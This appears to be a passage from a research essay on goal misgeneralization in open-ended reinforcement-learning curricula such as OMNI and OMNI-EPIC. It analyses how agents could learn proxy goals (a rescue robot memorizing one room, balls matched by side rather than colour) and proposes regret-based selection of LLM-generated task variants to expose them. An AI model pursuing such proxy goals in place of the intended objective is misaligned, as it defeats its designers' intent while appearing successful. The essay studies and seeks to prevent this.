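2. A model of interestingness favours tasks that a person would describe as different from the ones the agent has mastered.
3. A distinguishing level often differs from a mastered one in a detail that such a description would omit or treat as minor.

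If so, the judge doesn't prefer distinguishing levels and may discard them. Nobody seems to have tested this conclusion experimentally, so the case for it depends on its three premises, all of which are too strong as stated. But much of the argument still holds for systems such as OMNI-EPIC, where a fixed layout can be part of the task.

### A person who is always in the same room

In OMNI-EPIC's search-and-rescue task, for example, the person is always in the same upstairs room. The intended goal is to rescue the person wherever they are. A proxy goal that would earn the same reward is to go to that room, attach the tether to whatever is there and return to the entrance. The robot could even collect the small reward for exploring by following one memorized tour of the building.

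If the person were across the hall, a robot with this proxy goal would open the doors and climb the stairs as skilfully as before, but it would end up in an empty room. The table compares moving the person across the hall with two changes that sound more interesting.

| Change | How someone might describe it | Would it expose the proxy goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Add smoke and falling debris | A rescue in dangerous conditions | No |
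| Add a third floor, with the person in the same room | A bigger building to search | No |
| Move the person across the hall | The same rescue | Yes |

The first two changes could make the robot more capable without giving it any reason to look for the person. The task permits this proxy goal, but whether an agent would learn it is untested, because the task comes from the long run in which Faldor and colleagues didn't train any agents.

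Another task from that run has a less obvious flaw. The robot has to push a red ball into a red goal and a blue ball into a blue goal. The description gives exact coordinates, which put each ball on the same side of the field as its goal, with red on one side and blue on the other. A robot could succeed by matching the colours or by keeping each ball on its own side. If the goals were swapped, only matching the colours would work, but a one-line summary of the task would stay the same.

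Faldor and colleagues nearly endorse the sceptic's view of what judges find boring. They give "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions" as an example of environments that are learnable but not meaningful. Yet moving the target exposed the proxy goal in CoinRun.

The effect of moving the goal depends on how far it moves. In one of OMNI-EPIC's starting tasks, the goalposts are 3 metres apart and the ball has a radius of half a metre. Suppose a robot always kicks the ball towards the middle of where the goal used to be. If the goal moves sideways by up to a metre, the ball still fits between the posts, so the robot has no reason to change its aim. If the goal moves by 2 metres, the ball misses, and the robot has a reason to correct its aim. Faldor and colleagues are therefore right that many such variations are pointless, but the descriptions of a pointless variation and a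 corrective one can be almost identical.

### How much a "boring" label matters

Suppose a curriculum chooses among levels, all with the same learning progress, and 10% of them are distinguishing. A judge calls all the distinguishing levels boring and all the others interesting. If the curriculum uses OMNI's penalty, which multiplies the weight of anything boring by 0.001, the distinguishing levels' share of training becomes

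(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.00011

or about 0.011%. An agent that trains on 1.6 million levels would see fewer than 200 distinguishing ones instead of 160,000. Domain randomization needed a far larger share than this in all three of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied.

This is the worst case, because the judge makes exactly the wrong decision every time. The outcome depends on how often it rejects each kind of level:

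| Distinguishing levels called boring | Other levels called boring | Distinguishing share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 35.5% |

A strict judge doesn't lower the share of distinguishing levels if it rejects them at the same rate as other levels. It raises that share if it more often rejects variations that wouldn't have corrected the agent, such as new wall patterns with the cheese still in the corner. The sceptical argument therefore holds only if the judge rejects distinguishing levels more often than the rest, which a judge that rejects small changes doesn't necessarily do.

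Researchers could measure these rates without training an agent, though nobody seems to have done so. They could describe a few hundred CoinRun levels in words, some with the coin moved and some with only new terrain, and ask a language model which would be interesting for an agent that had mastered the original game.

The calculation also doesn't describe OMNI as built, because OMNI weights tasks, not layouts. Zhang and colleagues explain that Crafter generates a different landscape for every episode, and BabyAI rearranges its rooms and objects, regardless of the judge's output.

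OMNI's kitchen experiment lacks this protection. The prompt describes the kitchen as having "fixed object placements and configuration". GPT-4 can specify what the agent should achieve, such as having picked up the apple, but not where the apple should start. One suggested task was to recognize and locate the coffee machine, which counts as complete once the machine is visible. If the agent always starts in the same place, it could learn which way to turn without learning what a coffee machine looks like.

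The controls make such shortcuts easier. If the agent needs to pick up the object named in the task and that object is in view, the simulator automatically applies the "pick up" action to it. An agent could walk to a remembered spot, use "pick up" and get the apple without being able to tell it from a tomato. A better judge of interestingness couldn't fix this, because none of the tasks it can choose would move the apple.

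In OMNI-EPIC, the language model could move the apple, but if the original program fixes the apple's position, the move has to be a new task. The judge must approve that task, and a rejected task gets no training at all, which is harsher than a weight of 0.001. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their task generator could in principle get stuck proposing kinds of task that the judge keeps rejecting as too similar to old ones, although they consider this unlikely. But GPT-4o's rejections had little effect on their main run with training, so the greater risk is probably that Claude never proposes moving the target.

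### One agent with many instructions

It is hard to dispute that, for an agent with a single task, only levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal penalize the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different formal setting. It finds that training may produce an agent that pursues a substantially different objective in new situations if the training environment is ambiguous between that objective and the intended one.

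But an agent that learns many tasks also has to be told which one to do, and that instruction can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a room where a ball is always on the left and a key always on the right, an agent that trains only on "go to the ball" could learn to go left. If the instruction in half of its episodes is instead "go to the key", going left fails in those episodes, so the new task penalizes the old proxy goal without any change to the room.

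The formal definition can cover this case if the instruction counts as part of the level. The intended goal is then to do what the instruction says, and an episode with the key instruction distinguishes that goal from the goal of going left. In OMNI, a judge that favours new tasks could supply such episodes without any information about proxy goals.

BabyAI provides this kind of variation. For task selection, Zhang and colleagues count "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as the same task, "go to some object", and the game fills in the object. A blue ball may therefore be the target in one episode and a distraction in the next. An agent that ignored the instruction would do badly, however the judge rated the task.

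However, the agent could learn a separate proxy goal for each instruction. In the room that never changes, it could always succeed by going left for "ball" and right for "key". OMNI's kitchen agent could also learn one route for the apple and another for the fridge. More tasks would then only give it more routes to memorize. To learn what the words refer to, it needs both several instructions and a layout that changes.

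OMNI-EPIC's agents don't get even the first of these benefits, because each agent specializes in one task and has no instruction to attend to. A single agent trained on all the tasks would have to retrieve objects in several different surroundings. A new building usually puts the target in a new place, so a large, interesting change could also include the small change in position that corrects a proxy goal.

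This is probably the best reason to expect interesting tasks to help. But changes of scenery work only against the proxy goals they happen to disrupt. For example, the object to kick or push in OMNI-EPIC's short run was usually red. An agent could learn to approach red things, and moving the object to a different field wouldn't correct that.

### What experiments on diverse training measure

Experiments suggest that training on a variety of tasks helps agents cope with unfamiliar ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training a language model on 20,000 programming problems of a single kind with training it on 5,000 of each of four kinds. The varied set led to significantly better results on benchmarks outside the training problems and to less overfitting on easy problems. Both sets were the same size, so the improvement can't be due to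 extra practice. With another model, the varied set also worked better than 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

In mazes, varied levels can train agents well even without a clever curriculum. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on ten difficult hand-designed mazes. Its method, PATH, had a mean score of up to 98%, while the two regret-based methods, ACCEL and PLR, scored around 80%. PATH's initial stage of random exploration was already enough for near-perfect performance, which the paper attributes to the broad range of mazes that stage covers.

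Neither paper deliberately gave its agents a proxy goal, so neither result shows what the agents were pursuing. Programming benchmarks and new mazes can show whether a model solves unfamiliar problems or an agent finds its way. Even a robot that had memorized the person's room could do well in a test with unfamiliar furniture, as long as the person didn't move.

Improving an agent's ability alone can even be dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned idea of what is rewarding. If that idea is wrong, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. The paper concludes that measures that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong.

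Methods that maximize the diversity of training might still produce many distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied such methods in the context of goal misgeneralization, and thought they might help to the extent that they increase training on these levels. No such study seems to have appeared since, though one could easily have been missed. Brown and Young come closest in scale, but they didn't test a curriculum that seeks diversity.

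Describing the goal in words may also help. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained agents to follow written directions using vision. Their system generated additional descriptions of paths the agents had taken, so the agents trained on more varied goals. It outperformed several alternatives by a large margin. The experiment supports the idea that agents can learn to follow new instructions from a wide range of examples, but it didn't test proxy goals either.

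Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite Starace's 2023 study of whether describing tasks in natural language could make an agent more likely to adopt the intended goal. They regard this as complementary to choosing better levels. The wording could matter when training rewards two goals equally, because the agent's existing associations with the words might favour one of them.

An agent without such associations gets less help. Suppose it learns the word "coin" only from CoinRun levels that have the coin at the end. Its rewards would be the same whether "get the coin" meant that or "get to the end". A person would understand the sentence, but the agent needs either prior knowledge of coins or some levels where the coin is somewhere else.

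### What the judges are asked to favour

The premise that judges favour whatever people would call different is also too simple. In BabyAI, OMNI prompts GPT-4 to help the agent learn a wide range of skills, so that it will be ready for new requests and can transfer what it has learned to other environments. A judge that applied this purpose would have a reason to value tasks in which the target has moved.

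But the worked examples in the same prompt apply a narrower rule, under which recombinations of familiar actions are boring. For example, "go to some object, then go to some object" counts as boring for an agent that can already open doors and go to objects.

The task of going to two objects could be important for an agent that has seen only one-step instructions. Such an agent might have learned to do whatever the instruction names, in any order. This proxy goal leads to the same behaviour as following the stated order until an instruction has at least two steps, and going to two objects is about the simplest such case.

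Rejecting that task would probably do little harm here, because another task that could correct the agent is approved in the same example. That task, "go to some object, then put some object next to some other object", also has an order, and it is approved because putting objects next to each other is new. The filter becomes a problem when all the tasks that would expose a proxy goal are recombinations of familiar actions.

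OMNI-EPIC's judge has more freedom, since a task can pass by being useful according to humans. GPT-4o could approve of moving the person in the rescue task because a rescuer who checks only one room isn't very useful. Some of the tasks in the long run do vary their layouts. Of the 14 tasks from that run that Faldor and colleagues describe in full, four place something at random. In one of the four, it is a ball the robot has to retrieve, and in another, it is the zones the robot has to kick a ball into. The team picked the 14 tasks by hand to show the run's range, so we can't tell from them how common such variation was overall.

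Human interest in the broad sense may also include small changes. Zhang and colleagues mention children who unknowingly acquire skills through play. A toddler may repeatedly drop a spoon from a high chair at slightly different angles and be fascinated each time. Language models may have missed some of this interest, but researchers could ask for it explicitly in a prompt.

### Asking a different question

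A person might well say that moving the victim across the hall would not be interesting, but if asked how a robot could cheat in this rescue task, the same person might immediately notice that the victim is always in the same room. This weakens the premise that descriptions leave out the important details, because which details they leave out depends on the question being asked.

The same could be true of a language model. Claude added "for now" when it fixed the person's location, which suggests that the model was not far from varying the location. OMNI-EPIC's judge reads the program for each task, including the coordinates of the target and the function that starts a new episode. It has enough information to point out that the target never moves, but it is prompted only to judge whether the task is interesting.

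A prompt could instead ask the model to list features that always accompany success in training but aren't part of the goal. For the two balls, a good answer would mention that each ball starts on the same side as its goal. The system could then request levels without that pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) already proposes something similar, using a language model's feedback against proxy goals.

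It is unclear how well a model would identify what to vary. Position and colour are easy to suggest, but episode length, which mattered in Shah and colleagues' game with monsters and shields, is not. In their tree-chopping game, even a complete list of the program's constants would not have revealed the problem directly, because the problem depended on the agent's growing skill.

Testing models on these published examples could be misleading, since a recent model may have been trained on descriptions of them. A better test would use new games in which researchers hide an unintended cue. They could count how often a model identified the cue from the program alone and how many irrelevant features it suggested. Even if only one of fifty suggested features were the real cue, the answer would still be useful if the system could test all fifty with little compute.

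### Describing the learner

In OMNI's synonym experiment, the judge made better decisions once its prompt included an explanation of what the agent didn't know. A similar explanation might help with proxy goals. In the rescue prompt, the explanation could be that the robot has completed the task only with the person in one particular room, so nobody knows whether it can search. The judge would then be less likely to treat moving the person as a repeat.

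Someone has to notice that fact before they can put it in a prompt, but software could help by recording the starting state of every episode and listing whatever had never changed. Nobody would have to guess the proxy goal. The list would be long, however, and would include constants such as the strength of gravity and the shape of the robot. The language model could use common sense to decide which of them the robot might be relying on.

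A policy that people can read would narrow down the list further. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of SYMPOL, a method that produces policies as decision trees. In the training environment, an agent has to avoid lava that never moves and reach a goal that is always in the top right corner. The researchers then checked for goal misgeneralization in environments with the goal in a random place and the lava in varying locations. A tree makes goal misgeneralization easier to diagnose because people can see which features affect the agent's decisions. The final policy in the case study solves the randomized environments and is still readable.

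Most agents in this field use neural networks, which nobody can read in the same way. Such an agent's training history is easier to describe than what the agent has learned from it.

### Randomizing within each task

It may be simpler to keep the language model's choice of task and vary the levels separately. If the rescue program placed the person in one of the eight rooms at random, the person would be outside the original room in 87.5% of episodes. Domain randomization needed far smaller shares of distinguishing levels in the mazes. Regret and judgements of interestingness may be unnecessary when someone has anticipated the proxy goal.

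Crafter and BabyAI already work this way. OMNI-EPIC could come closer if it prompted Claude to vary, at the start of each episode, the position of anything the robot has to find, push or reach.

Randomizing helps only if it breaks the association between the proxy goal and the intended one. In the task with two balls, a program could move the whole red side of the field to a new place and the whole blue side to another. The positions would vary widely, but each ball would still start beside its own goal. Swapping the goals independently of the balls in half the episodes would break that pairing.

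Varied tasks are also harder to learn. Within OMNI-EPIC's limit on training, some agents that can memorize a route might not learn to search a building. The archive would then list more failures, and Claude might propose easier tasks in response. These changes could look like a loss of progress, even if the earlier successes had been less impressive than they seemed.

The main weakness is that a program randomizes only what its author thought of. If the robot had learned to look for the colour of the person's clothes, and that colour never changed, varying the person's room wouldn't help. Varying everything at once isn't practical, because most combinations could be impossible or irrelevant.

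A language model can help choose the settings of a task, as well as new tasks. *cMALC-D* (2025) uses one to guide a curriculum for agents that control traffic, with settings that vary between training runs. On one of its three road networks, the average delay was about 147 with this curriculum and 339 without one. Domain randomization often came third or fourth among the methods. On the other two networks, training without a curriculum frequently came second, so the benefit depended on the network. These results concern traffic flow, not proxy goals.

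### Letting a model propose levels and regret select them

The remaining option is to give the language model and the regret estimate different jobs. The model's sense of interestingness would help decide which skills to teach, and regret would decide which levels to teach them in:

1. A language model proposes a task and a judge approves it.
2. A language model writes, say, 20 versions of the task with the same goal and success check. It can change positions, colours, the number of objects, the length of the episode or anything else that leaves the goal intact.
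3. The system runs the current agent in each version without training it and estimates its regret.
4. The agent trains mainly on the versions with the highest regret, and the system repeats the process as the agent improves.

The model now only has to include the important change among its proposals, not identify it. If one of the 20 versions moves the person to another room and the robot has already mastered the other 19, choosing at random would give that version 5% of the training, while choosing by regret would give it nearly all of the training until the robot learned to search.

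ACCEL succeeded when its edits could move the cheese. A language model could build on this by suggesting a much wider range of edits than the researchers gave ACCEL, including some they had not considered, such as removing the monsters or making the episode eight times as long.

The theory gives some support to this arrangement even if the model's proposals are imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a weaker form of their guarantee holds when the adversary doesn't find the levels with the highest regret. The bound gets worse in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. If the model proposes a level almost as bad for the agent as the worst possible one, most of the protection remains. If none of the proposed levels moves the person, the shortfall could be almost the entire reward, and the guarantee would offer very little protection.

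They also expect this approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable system should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret. That is reasonable, but a model that writes excellent programs might still keep proposing the same few kinds of change. Jiang and colleagues' evidence that language models give repetitive answers is a reason to check for this.

Regret estimates would also need to improve. Zhang and colleagues object that in environments involving chance, methods based on regret may favour random levels over ones the agent can learn from. For example, suppose a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip, whatever the robot does. The highest reward so far soon reaches 1 and the average is about 0.5, so the practical estimate of regret stays near 0.5. The true regret is zero, because no policy could do better.

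If the person is across the hall and the robot has never found them, the same estimate is zero, although the true regret could be close to 1. The system would choose the coin flip over the level that could correct the robot.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best possible reward with a separate policy. In this example, a second robot would correct both errors. If trained with the person across the hall, it could show that the reward is available there. In the level with the coin flip, it would average 0.5 like the first robot, so the estimated regret would fall to zero.

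This would be slow if every version needed its own robot. At OMNI-EPIC's pace of about an hour per task, 20 versions would take about 20 hours. The system could use the language model again to shortlist the versions most likely to reveal a proxy goal, though this would bring back some dependence on the model's judgement. Training one robot across all 20 versions might make the comparison faster.

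The language model would also have to leave the success check unchanged. If it rewrote the check along with the level, the new check might reward the robot for reaching the person's old room, and going there would then produce no regret. Keeping the check fixed, as EnvHarness does, avoids this mistake only if the original check tests whether the robot reached the person rather than a particular room.

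Nobody seems to have tested this whole arrangement against a known proxy goal. DiCode has a language model write varied worlds, but it selects them by success rates. Researchers could run a direct test by starting with a maze where the cheese is always in the corner and having a language model edit it, without telling the model about the corner. They could then train separate agents on mazes selected at random, by interestingness and by regret, and test all the agents with the cheese elsewhere.

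If neither the designers nor the model thinks of the right change, no method of selecting from the available levels will help. For cases like this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which an agent tries to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and can ask an expert what to do, but is penalised for asking. A rescue robot that found nobody in the usual room could ask for help instead of returning to the entrance alone, but only if it treated the empty room as a sign that something was wrong.
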